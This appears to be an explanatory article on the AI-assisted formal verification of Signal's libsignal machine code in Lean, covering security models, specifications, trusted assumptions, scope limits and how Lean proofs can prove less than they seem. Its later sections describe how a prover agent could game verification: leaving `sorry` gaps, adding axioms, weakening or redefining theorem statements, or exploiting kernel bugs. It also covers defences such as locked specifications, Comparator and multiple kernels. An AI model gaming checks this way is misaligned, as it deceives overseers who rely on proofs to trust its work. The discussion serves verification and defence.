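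The model can also represent a quantum computer with one more rule, which lets the attacker derive a Diffie-Hellman private key from the public one. But it does not account for the strength of the actual encryption. If a cipher revealed half of every message, a symbolic theorem about it would still be true, because no rule lets the attacker learn half a message.

In a computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with limited computing time. Security takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the attacker either the real session key or a random string of the same length, and the attacker has to say which it is. The attacker's advantage is

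Adv = |Pr(says "real" when the key is real) − Pr(says "real" when it is random)|.

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who knows the key has an advantage of almost 1. Partial knowledge of the key also gives an advantage. An attacker who has learned only the first bit can say "real" whenever that bit matches. This happens every time with the real key and half the time with a random string, so the advantage is 1/2.

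Nobody can prove outright that the advantage is small, because nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. A computational proof instead shows that breaking the protocol would be about as hard as breaking one of its components. It usually goes in steps. The first replaces a Diffie-Hellman result with a random number. If the attacker behaves differently afterward, the attacker can tell the two apart and has therefore broken Diffie-Hellman. Later steps replace the derived keys and then the encrypted messages, until nothing the attacker sees depends on the real secret. Adding up the cost of each step gives a bound of this general form:

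Adv(protocol) ≤ n² · Adv(Diffie-Hellman) + n · Adv(encryption) + …

Here n is the number of conversations. Factors like n² appear because the proof involves guessing in advance which participants or conversations the attacker will target. With a billion conversations (about 2^30) and an advantage of 2^−100 against Diffie-Hellman, the first term is 2^60 · 2^−100 = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. This is still tiny, but much larger than the 2^−100 for Diffie-Hellman alone. Readers therefore need actual numbers to judge how much security a theorem provides when it states only that the advantage is "small".

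*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports ten theorems. According to EconoTimes and the anoni.net community, the main guarantees divide between the two models as follows.

| Guarantee | Model | Attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the PQXDH handshake | symbolic | conventional or future quantum |
| Confidentiality and authenticity of messages | computational | conventional |
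| Forward secrecy of messages | computational | conventional |
| Post-compromise security | computational | conventional |
| Recovery from theft against a quantum attacker, through SPQR | not proved | |

The computational theorems cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together, under stated assumptions about the cryptographic components. For SPQR, they show only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet. This guarantee is useful because carelessly combining two keys can weaken a secure one, and SPQR added a lot of new code to every conversation. Signal added SPQR so that conversations could recover from a theft even against a quantum attacker, but the theorems do not establish that they can.

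The quantum result covers only secrecy, and only in the model that assumes perfect encryption. PQXDH still relies on conventional cryptography to verify who is at the other end, so someone with a working quantum computer could impersonate people. Impersonation is a less urgent problem than loss of secrecy, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them in twenty years, whereas an impostor needs the quantum computer during the conversation.

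### Writing the specifications and checking them

These definitions, exceptions and conditions all had to be written in Lean. Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were among the AI models that helped draft them, Antipov reports, and people reviewed every draft. Only Gemini agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification, so an agent that got stuck could not prove something easier instead.

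According to the DeepMind post that Schneier quotes, agents audited the finished proofs and marked about one percent of the codebase for a second look by a person. This saves a lot of reading, but it relies on the agents to spot their own possible mistakes. Using models from two companies for the drafting probably helps a little, since they may not make all the same mistakes.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a specification is the right one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on a cryptography blog, warns that Lean proofs in this field are highly sensitive to how people state the theorem. If a specification is too strong, it is false, so the provers fail and somebody looks into it. This would happen with a definition of forward secrecy that leaves out late messages. But a specification that is too weak, like the sorting rule that an empty list satisfies, can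 be proved without trouble.

A reviewer can look for weak specifications by breaking the program on purpose. In August, Symbolic Software (2026) published an example that models an older Signal handshake followed by three messages. In the correct model, Alice checks a signature on one of Bob's keys and stops if it is invalid. The company deleted the one character that makes her stop, so she still checks the signature but ignores the result. Verifpal then found that one of the model's six properties, the confidentiality of the first message, failed, while the other five still passed. If the specification had included only those five, every check would have passed for a handshake that accepts forged signatures.

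DeepMind's researchers ran a similar test with two flaws that Signal had fixed long ago, and the specifications were strong enough to expose both. The theorems therefore exclude at least those two mistakes. To learn how many others they exclude, researchers would have to plant many more flaws of many kinds and count how many of the flawed versions still pass.

Another thing to check is whether a theorem's assumptions can ever be true together. Lean accepts this one without complaint:

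```
theorem looks_impressive (n : Int) (h : n < 3 ∧ 5 < n) :
    n = 1000 := by
  omega
```

A theorem about integers that are both less than 3 and greater than 5 applies to nothing, so any conclusion follows. That contradiction is obvious, but in a security theorem with dozens of conditions about who stole which key and when, two conditions may conflict without any reader noticing. The remedy is to also require a proof that an ordinary conversation between Alice and Bob can satisfy all the conditions at once.

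Neither method reveals an overlooked property. To find one, a reviewer can compare the specifications with lists that other people drew up independently. Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean* includes resistance to key-compromise impersonation, so someone who steals Alice's identity key cannot pose as Bob when talking to Alice. The OpenSSL Conference talk lists deniability among Signal's important guarantees, which means Bob cannot use a transcript to prove to outsiders that Alice wrote the messages. Deniability is not one of DeepMind's four properties, so a reader should not assume that "verified" includes it, though it may well hold.

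The specifications are about 18,000 lines long. If the project's five members divided the review equally and had no outside help, each had about 3,600 lines to read in four weeks, or 180 per working day. That is manageable, but it would mean that only one person read most lines closely. DeepMind has published the specifications, and having more people read them would probably now increase confidence more than further proofs would.

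### Earlier proofs about the design

Researchers had been proving results about Signal for about ten years before DeepMind's agents did. In *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol* (2017), which first circulated in 2016, Katriel Cohn-Gordon and colleagues gave the first security analysis of Signal's key agreement and Double Ratchet, using a computational model. Because little documentation existed, they reconstructed the protocol from its source code. Their theorems are about that reconstruction, and they left the question of whether the code matches it to others.

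When Signal published PQXDH in 2023, a group that included one of Signal's developers examined it with two programs, ProVerif for the symbolic model and CryptoVerif for the computational one. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) describes how they found problems in the written design and worked with Signal to improve it. A revised version followed a month later, according to Cryspen's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. One change made sure that a program could not mistake one kind of public key for another. The group proved the revised protocol secure in both models and also against an attacker who records traffic now and decrypts it later. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* has since begun translating this analysis into Lean, with security games and advantage bounds.

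The Triple Ratchet also had proofs from the beginning. Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues, who proposed it in a 2025 paper, argued that the combination stays secure as long as either of its two halves does. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how his company, Cryspen, worked with Signal on SPQR from the first designs to the implementation. DeepMind's theorem about the code covers only the case in which the Double Ratchet is the half that stays secure. Researchers have therefore proved more about the security of Signal's design against quantum attackers than DeepMind has proved about the security of its code.

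A proof about a design can miss flaws if it simplifies the design. The Double Ratchet is so complicated that until recently nobody had managed to analyze its full specification with automated tools. Earlier work simplified it or left parts out, and found nothing wrong with forward secrecy. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) then analyzed the whole mechanism in ProVerif and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy. They confirmed two in Signal's main implementation, and the third was in the specification. Signal's developers have fixed all three.

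The earlier theorems were true, but they were about a simpler protocol than the one on people's phones. DeepMind's agents reasoned about the compiled program, which leaves much less room for a mismatch between the proof and the software. The researchers also found mistakes in an earlier written analysis of the Double Ratchet.

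## Which code the proofs cover and what they assume

The compiled program in DeepMind's theorems is one the researchers built to use libsignal, not the Signal app. They needed it because libsignal is a library, a collection of functions for other programs to use. Their small program, libsignal-cli, runs from the command line, sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they combined it with libsignal 0.105.4 and spqr, Signal's library for the post-quantum ratchet, and compiled everything for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler.

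Antipov reports that the proofs cover about 560 KB of code, or 140,000 instructions. These figures agree because each AArch64 instruction is four bytes. The 6.5 million lines of proof average about 46 per instruction. A program like this normally contains only the library functions it uses, and EconoTimes points out that DeepMind did not verify all of libsignal.

### From an instruction to a security property

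A theorem about secrecy concerns keys and messages, while a processor only moves and combines numbers. Proofs about machine code usually connect the two in layers. The midpoint calculation is small enough to show the lower ones. For non-negative numbers, a compiler can turn low + (high − low)/2 into three AArch64 instructions:

```
sub w1, w1, w0           // w1 becomes high − low
add w0, w0, w1, lsr #1   // w0 becomes low plus half of that
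ret                      // return to the caller
```

At the start, low is in register w0 and high is in register w1. Registers are small storage slots inside the processor. The `lsr #1` at the end shifts the binary digits one place to the right, which halves the number and rounds down.

A formal description of the processor has a rule for each instruction. The rule for `sub` subtracts one register from another, stores the lowest 32 bits of the result and moves on to the instruction four bytes later. The register w1 is the lower half of a 64-bit register called x1, and writing to w1 sets the upper half to zero. If the description left the upper half unchanged, it would give wrong predictions for any code that reads x1 afterward.

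The next theorem covers the whole function. Whenever the processor starts these instructions with low ≤ high, it returns to the caller with the midpoint in w0 and memory unchanged. If low is 1,000,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, w1 becomes 1,000,000,000 and w0 becomes 1,500,000,000. The condition about memory is essential because a function could return the right midpoint and still overwrite a stored key. Once the theorem is proved, a prover can treat every call to the function as a single step, ignoring its instructions.

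A protocol step, such as sending a message, combines many functions. Its theorem also needs a dictionary between bytes and protocol, which might specify, for example, that the 32 bytes at a certain address are the current chain value. Suppose the program's memory represents the session state S, and the protocol prescribes

Send(S, m) = (S′, c),

where m is the message, c is the encrypted message and S′ is the state of the session afterward. The theorem states that the compiled code outputs c and leaves memory that represents S′. In the toy chain, code that starts with 5731 has to end with 8443, and it must not leave 5731 behind for a thief to copy. A missing check would also come to light here. If the protocol requires Alice's phone to stop at an invalid signature and the compiled code carries on, the theorem is false and no prover can complete it.

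When the code matches the protocol at every step, an attacker cannot make the code do anything the protocol would not do, so a security theorem about the protocol also holds for the code. Lean checks the connections between the layers as strictly as it checks the rest of the proof.

### Machine code or source code

Signal's engineers write libsignal in Rust, and a proof could have covered only the Rust code. It would then hold for the compiled program only if the compiler made no mistakes, and compilers do make them. The standard Rust compiler uses LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, to translate an intermediate form of the program into processor instructions. A research tool called arm-tv checks this translation for AArch64 processors, and its developers used it to find 45 bugs that made LLVM produce wrong code.

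Rust also lacks a finished specification. The security company zkSecurity points out in its research notes that the Rust compiler's behavior, for now, defines what a Rust program means, so anyone who wants certainty ends up looking at machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives further reasons for working with machine code, after a project that proved the behavior of a complete Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers. A full model of the machine is smaller than a full model of a programming language, and it covers programs from many compilers and languages. It also covers routines that programmers write directly in assembly, the readable form of machine code, as they often do in cryptography for speed.

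Proofs about machine code are harder to write. Rust's rules, for instance, prevent two parts of a program from changing the same data at once unless the programmer takes special steps. After compilation only addresses are left, so a prover has to show repeatedly that writing to one address does not change what is stored at another. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues call verifying assembly against a realistic model of the machine a challenging task. Other projects translate Rust into Lean instead, which preserves more of the program's structure but requires users to trust the translator.

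The choice also ties the result to one build, because the theorems cover only 560,000 particular bytes. A new version of libsignal, a newer compiler or a different optimization setting would produce different bytes, and someone would have to recheck the proofs and repair them where necessary before the theorems applied to the new build. A proof about source code still applies after recompilation, as long as the compiler works correctly.

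VPNLab reports that DeepMind's researchers did not verify the mobile apps and expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, an iPhone runs a different build from the Linux test program, so applying the theorems to an iPhone requires assuming that the compiler translated the Rust code correctly there. Machine-code proofs were supposed to remove that assumption, so their main advantage is weaker for people who use Signal on a phone.

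Still, the proofs are good evidence about the apps, because a logical mistake in the Rust code, such as a forgotten check, would almost certainly appear in every build, including the one DeepMind verified. Compiler errors and code that differs between platforms could introduce flaws on a phone, but these are much narrower categories than programming mistakes in general. Signal could narrow them further by having the same proofs redone for the files it ships.

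### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must be correct for the theorems to be true of the real program.

| Trusted part | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|
| Specifications, about 18,000 lines | The theorems mean less than readers suppose |
| Description of AArch64, about 8,000 lines | The theorems hold for a processor that nobody makes |
| Lean's kernel | A false proof could pass |
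| Assumptions about cryptographic components | An attacker could break a component and so get around the protocol |
| Processor, memory and operating system | The program might not run as the description predicts |

The description of AArch64 is easier to check than the specifications because engineers can run the same instructions on a real processor and in Lean, millions of times if needed, and compare the results. Such testing can miss errors, but it would probably reveal a mistake in a common instruction quickly. It also helps if many projects share one description. In its own verification project, the Ethereum Foundation treats a public model of the RISC-V instruction set, maintained by a dedicated task group, as its ultimate source of truth.

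Lean's standard kernel is written in C++, so a proof that doesn't depend on the Rust compiler still depends on a C++ compiler. The independent kernels reduce this risk. Lean (2026) lists some written in Rust and in Lean itself, and notes that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would reveal alone. A compiler error would have to affect two differently written programs in the same way to let a false proof through both.

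The proofs can make two kinds of assumption about cryptographic components, or primitives. One is that a mathematical problem is hard, which no proof about Signal's code could establish. The other is that a piece of code correctly computes what the mathematics prescribes. This can be proved, and Microsoft's work on SymCrypt proves it for a number of algorithms. The distinction matters because the signature flaws that Claude models found in cryptographic libraries were in the code, not the mathematics. VPNLab says only that the proofs assume the building blocks are sound, so a reader who wants to rely on the theorems would need to check which assumption they make for each component.

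The proofs assume that the processor, memory chips and operating system work correctly, which is easy to overlook because every program depends on them. The operating system has to load the program unaltered and keep other programs out of its memory, and the memory chips have to return the numbers that the program stored. If any of these fails, the proof is still correct, but it no longer describes the program that is running.

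Chaudhuri and colleagues' figure of 26,000 lines includes only the specifications and the description of AArch64, so Signal's security depends on more than those lines. The figure is still impressive because, before the proofs, a reviewer who wanted the same assurance about the test program would have had to understand all of its code and the compiler.

### What the proofs leave out

DeepMind's researchers excluded several parts of Signal that people use every day, including group chats, which they left for future work. In a Signal group, each member sends the others a key over one-to-one sessions and then uses it to encrypt messages to the whole group. The proofs are relevant to those sessions, but they do not show that the group code uses the keys correctly or replaces them when somebody leaves.

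The proofs exclude multiple devices, which limits what they show about recovery from a theft of keys. The protocol treats a linked laptop as another party with its own sessions, as *From Specs to Apps* explains. A separate layer of software, called Sesame, creates, selects and deletes these sessions, and may start a new one when a message fails to decrypt. Earlier researchers had shown that this flexibility rules out some stronger forms of post-compromise security, and *From Specs to Apps* reproduced the result in its models of both Signal and WhatsApp. A single session can recover from a theft of keys while the conversation as a whole does not, so DeepMind's theorem about recovery guarantees less than readers may expect if they think of a chat as one continuous session.

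Key generation is the code that chooses private numbers. In the toy exchange, Alice recovered from the theft because her phone picked a new number, 9, that the thief could not predict. If her phone always picked 9, the thief could immediately read the conversation again, even if the rest of the code followed the protocol perfectly. A symbolic model cannot detect this flaw because it treats every fresh number as unguessable by definition. A computational model normally assumes good randomness. Proofs in this field therefore commonly exclude key generation, even though weak random numbers have the same effect as a broken protocol.

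The proofs do not cover side channels either. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret code one digit at a time and stops at the first difference. It takes slightly longer when more of the leading digits are right, so someone who can measure the time learns something about the secret. A version that always compares every digit gives the same answers, and both versions satisfy a specification that covers only the answers. An instruction description like the one for `sub` above specifies the result of a subtraction but not how long the processor takes or how much power it uses.

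Researchers can rule out many timing leaks by proving that any two runs of a program that differ only in their secrets execute the same instructions in the same order and use the same memory addresses. Mazzucato and colleagues developed a logic for comparing runs of machine code in this way. Nasrabadi also dealt with side channels that arise inside the processor. Testing for timing leaks is simpler. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software that a proof tool checked, and the researchers had to add two separate programs, TIMECOP and dudect, to check for timing leaks that the proofs did not address.

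DeepMind's decision to work with machine code would help in proving that code always takes the same time to run. A compiler can replace such code with faster code whose running time varies, since both give the same answers. A proof about the compiled program could rule this out, but a proof about the Rust code could not. The description of AArch64 is already a large part of what such a proof would need.

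Finally, the proofs do not cover the rest of the app, which includes the screens, the contact list, the notifications and the database that keeps sessions between launches. This code calls libsignal and can misuse it, for example by showing a message under the wrong name or keeping old keys that libsignal was designed to discard. *From Specs to Apps* provides some evidence about one real app, Signal Desktop. The researchers recorded the app's calls to cryptographic functions and the network, and a program checked whether a formal model permitted each one. The main recording contained 995 observations of messages being sent or received, and every step conformed to the model. When the researchers deliberately removed a signature check, the program detected it.

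The recordings complement DeepMind's theorems because they come from the real desktop app, with its own code calling libsignal. They cover only what happened during recording, whereas the theorems cover every possible input to a program that nobody uses for chatting. A flaw in the app that appears only in unusual circumstances could escape both.

### WhatsApp and Google Messages

Schneier quotes a Wired article that calls the project further independent validation of the cryptography protecting Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. This is more careful than the 9to5Mac headline about WhatsApp being secure, because it refers to the cryptography and not to the apps. The apps share important parts of a design, but researchers had already proved a good deal about that design, and DeepMind's new contribution concerned the code.

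For that contribution to carry over, WhatsApp would have to run the same code. *From Specs to Apps* examined WhatsApp Web, the version that runs in a browser, as it stood in November 2025. It uses a modified version of libsignal, and its code is JavaScript. The researchers found these differences from Signal Desktop:

| | Signal Desktop | WhatsApp Web |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum secret in the handshake | yes | no |
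| Hides the sender's identity from the server | yes | no |
| Read receipts | encrypted like messages | handled by the server |

DeepMind's proof that the handshake stays confidential against a future quantum computer depends on the post-quantum secret. WhatsApp Web lacks that secret, so the theorem would be false for it.

Signal and WhatsApp Web differ more subtly in their read receipts. When Bob reads a message from Alice but does not answer, his phone returns an encrypted receipt in Signal. Because the conversation has changed direction, the receipt can carry a new Diffie-Hellman key. In WhatsApp Web the receipt carries no key, and Bob sends a new one only when he writes something or reacts to a message. Signal may therefore recover sooner after keys are stolen. The researchers found no attack based on this difference and do not conclude from it alone that WhatsApp is weaker.

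They also proved authentication and secrecy of the first shared key for their model of WhatsApp Web, and the app's recorded behavior conformed to the model. This gives WhatsApp's users some formal evidence, but it covers only one version of the browser app and a limited set of recordings, and WhatsApp may have changed its software since. It is still better evidence about WhatsApp than anything DeepMind published, because it comes from studying WhatsApp itself.

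According to VPNLab, DeepMind's post mentions that the Signal protocol protects Google Messages. If Google Messages runs the verified functions unchanged, the results are good evidence about that part of the app; otherwise, they are evidence only about a related program.

### Secure code on an insecure phone

Proofs about libsignal can't stop the operating system, or spyware with enough control over the phone, from reading a message before Signal encrypts it or after Signal decrypts it. Some readers doubted that the proofs matter. A commenter on Schneier's blog wrote, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." Clive Robinson agreed, arguing that one strong link in a weak chain can do more harm than all the weak links together.

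*From Specs to Apps* describes an experiment in which an app was altered to leak a secret key in three ways. The paper's monitoring program caught the leak when the key traveled in an extra message or in a new field of a protocol message. When the key was in the text of an ordinary chat message, the program could not distinguish it from something the user had typed. A proof about the protocol has the same limit. If malicious software on Alice's phone sends copies of her messages to a stranger, libsignal will correctly encrypt them for the stranger.

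Antipov mentions a published method of linking an outsider's device to someone's Signal account without using malicious software or breaking any cryptography. Once linked, the device is a legitimate recipient. In August, Signal added an automatic check of identity keys, which addresses the assumption that Alice and Bob have each other's correct keys, but DeepMind did not assess how the check works in the app.

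The commenters are right that the proofs do not make a phone safe, but "worse than nothing" is harder to defend. It would be true if people relied on Signal for secrets they would otherwise have kept off their phones, as some do. *From Specs to Apps* notes that officials use Signal and WhatsApp for highly classified communication despite government restrictions. But most people would otherwise send the same messages from the same phone with weaker protection.

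The proofs make attacks that work on many people at once much less likely to succeed. Signal's servers and the networks around them carry everyone's messages, so if the protocol code had a serious flaw, someone who controlled a server could exploit it against millions of users without breaking into their phones. Spyware usually has to get onto each phone separately, and every infection costs money and risks discovery, so a government that can afford to watch a hundred journalists this way may be unable to watch a whole country.

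The proofs also have some value after a phone is compromised. If border guards copy its contents and hand it back, forward secrecy protects messages the owner had already deleted, even if the guards' colleagues recorded the encrypted versions earlier. It does not protect messages still on the phone, or later ones if the guards installed spyware, which can read them on the screen. Robinson suggests countering spyware by encrypting messages on a separate device that never connects to the network, or with pencil and paper, though he admits that hardly anyone will go to the trouble.

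## How AI agents wrote the proofs and how Lean checked them

The prover agents, which Chaudhuri and colleagues describe as autonomous, started from specifications that people had already approved. Only a proof of the approved specification counted, so any number of failed attempts would waste nothing but computing time.

### From an approved statement to a finished proof

In Lean, a prover typically starts from a theorem with its proof missing. The word `sorry` marks the gap, and Lean lets the file through with a warning. The prover replaces `sorry` with an attempt. For the midpoint theorem, a first attempt might be:

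```
theorem midpoint_between (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  constructor
  · omega
```

Here `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals, and `omega` proves the first. Nothing proves the second, so Lean returns an error:

```
unsolved goals
case right
low high : Int
h : low ≤ high
⊢ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high
```

The message lists the numbers involved, the one fact the proof may use, and, after the sign ⊢, what remains to be proved. A language model can read this and add a second `omega`, which completes the proof. Other proof tools give similar feedback. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a failed proof gives the agent a precise error message, often with an input for which the program goes wrong.

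Long proofs need to be divided among agents, and Lean makes this fairly easy. Once a theorem is proved, other proofs can use it by name, regardless of how it was proved. An agent can outline a large proof as a series of smaller statements, put `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, under each, and leave other agents to fill the gaps. Proofs about machine code can naturally be divided by function.

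Lean also checks that the agents' proofs fit together. Suppose one agent proves that a function works for messages of up to 1,000 bytes, and another agent needs this result for a proof about sending any message. The second agent must first show that the message is no longer than 1,000 bytes. If it can't, Lean won't accept the combined proof, even though each agent did its own part correctly. Human teams often discover this kind of misunderstanding only when the finished program fails.

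Agents have also combined smaller theorems into a proof larger than any of the Signal proofs. Anthropic's Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Prove2Me keeps all the statements in a single tree and tracks which ones depend on which, so people and agents can work on different branches at the same time.

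DeepMind's provers have changed a good deal since 2024. The original AlphaProof learned by trial and error on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, for a combined score of 28 points. People had translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and the computation ran for days.

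AlphaProof Nexus (2026) is a framework for agents that alternate between calling a language model and calling Lean. Each agent receives a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change.

### Why the author does not matter

`omega` and other tools write out the elementary steps for the kernel in Lean's basic language. Every proof in that language has an exact statement attached to it, and a theorem works like a function that takes proofs of certain statements and returns a proof of another. For example, `Int.le_trans` takes a proof of a ≤ b and a proof of b ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c.

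Suppose h1 proves low ≤ mid and h2 proves mid ≤ high. The kernel reads `Int.le_trans h1 h2` from left to right. h1 sets a to low and b to mid, so h2 has to start with mid. It does, so the result is low ≤ high. If an agent writes `Int.le_trans h2 h1` instead, h2 sets b to high, and Lean rejects the proof because h1 starts with low, not high.

A proof with millions of lines consists of steps about as small as this one. The kernel works out what each step proves and compares the final result with the statement of the theorem, so an agent's claim of success has no effect on whether the proof is accepted. *The Prover Is the Judge* treats the agent as "an unreliable producer of code" that does not decide whether the code is correct.

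Checking by Lean's kernel also answers one of the doubts that Clive Robinson raised in a comment on Schneier's post, that language models have trouble with things that were not in their training data. A prover may write an invalid proof when a problem is unfamiliar, but the kernel will reject it. The doubt is more serious for the agents that help draft specifications, because only human reviewers can keep their mistakes out of the final theorem.

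### How an accepted file can prove less than it seems

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about mathematics in Lean, used them to explain how to interpret the phrase in its title. It said that AI-written Lean code carries real information, but advised readers to run some tests before relying on it. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

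The simplest check is for a leftover `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's warning about it is obvious in a short file but easy to overlook among thousands of other messages, and one gap undermines everything that depends on it.

An agent can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Int, n = 1000

theorem looks_proved : (2 : Int) = 1000 := shortcut 2
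```

The kernel accepts this file because the theorem does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms looks_proved` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including `shortcut`. An unfinished step appears in this list as `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`), so any other axiom in the list needs an explanation.

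Changing the statement is harder to spot. A prover that cannot prove the midpoint theorem for `Int32` could change the type back to `Int`, for which the theorem has a one-word proof. It could also keep the theorem's wording but redefine a term it uses, for instance so that everything counts as "secret". Lean's kernel would accept either version, with no `sorry` and no extra axiom.

The remedy is to keep an approved copy of the statement where the prover can't change it, then compare the finished theorem and its definitions with that copy. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for this. It takes one file with the trusted statements and another with the untrusted proofs, and checks that the proofs establish those statements. The gatekeeping step in AlphaProof Code applies the same principle.

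Comparison with an approved statement doesn't help if that statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a case. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version in Lean that tests the sum by subtracting the even number from it. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Since 6 − 20 is therefore 0, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20, and for every larger even number. All six kernels in the test accepted the theorem. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was correct only for 6.

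Honest authors make similar mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website, prompted by the Xena post, checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. It checked whether each file states what the page says, compiles, uses only the axioms the page names, and is accepted by a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, and the errors were in how people had described the theorems. The pages made 13 statements that claimed more than the files prove, and they left out an axiom that eight theorems depended on. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and in one example the list of axioms changed between two releases although nobody had touched the file.

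Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a broader criticism in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the accompanying Lean proof and concluded that the two do not correspond. A valid Lean proof can therefore leave open whether the written argument is valid. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation.

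The first criticism matters little for Signal. Any valid proof of the right theorem is enough, so the 6.5 million lines don't have to follow an argument that a person wrote down earlier. The second criticism applies fully to translating Signal's security goals into Lean, which is a good reason to have people review the specifications, as DeepMind did.

### Errors in Lean itself

All of this assumes that the kernel works. A checker that can accept a proof of a false statement is unsound, and it can then be made to accept a proof of any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that for many years people found very few errors of this kind. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and his *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, in independent checkers and in other proof assistants.

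On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed an error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who checked their proofs with Comparator were safe.

The next error was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It had no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated definitions, so a meaningless expression could go undetected there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction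 and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

The release notes of Lean (2026) acknowledge that this error also got past Comparator. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the error, but a week-old copy of it also accepted the disproof because of a different bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both up to date, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through.

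Later fixes weaken that reassurance slightly. According to Lean's release notes, one of them fixed a bug that had let both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept the same bogus proof, though a third kernel, lean4lean, was probably unaffected. Independent programs can contain the same mistake, particularly when their programmers worked from the same description. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug outside the kernel can also make a bogus proof look verified. An error in how Lean extracts pieces of text had let the security company display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. Lean's developers have since fixed this error too.

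By October they had gone beyond repairing single errors. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a finished proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a structure built from ordinary mathematical sets, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

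Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This apparent circularity would cause harm only if the official kernel had a bug and the proof depended on it by accident. Anyone can also recheck the proof with the other kernels. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program is more likely to cause trouble. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then to prove in Lean that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

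The July errors gave the developers reason to worry that a prover agent might fool the kernel if that were easier than finding a valid proof. Breitner, who is only one observer but is well placed to hear of such cases, has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The Collatz bug was hard to hit by accident, because an agent had to bypass Lean's normal checks and send a malformed definition straight to the kernel. The July fixes came out more than three months before DeepMind's announcement. An undiscovered error in Lean could still affect the Signal proofs, but a mistake in the 18,000 lines of specifications seems much more likely.

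### The proof that nobody can read

Robinson's main complaint was that nobody can read six million lines. People need to read only the trusted part, which is 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the 6.5 million. This takes longer than its size suggests, because a reviewer has to judge whether a definition of forward secrecy captures what Signal's users care about, and may spend an hour on ten lines. The 0.4% figure also holds only if no trusted line depends on a definition outside the trusted part, which an agent might have written. A thorough recheck has to confirm that none does.

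Mathematicians read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and they often value the reason more than the theorem. That understanding is lost when nobody reads the proof. The loss is smaller for Signal's engineers, who mainly need to know that the code meets its specification. Still, they might have learned from the argument, for instance, which checks in libsignal are essential and which are redundant.

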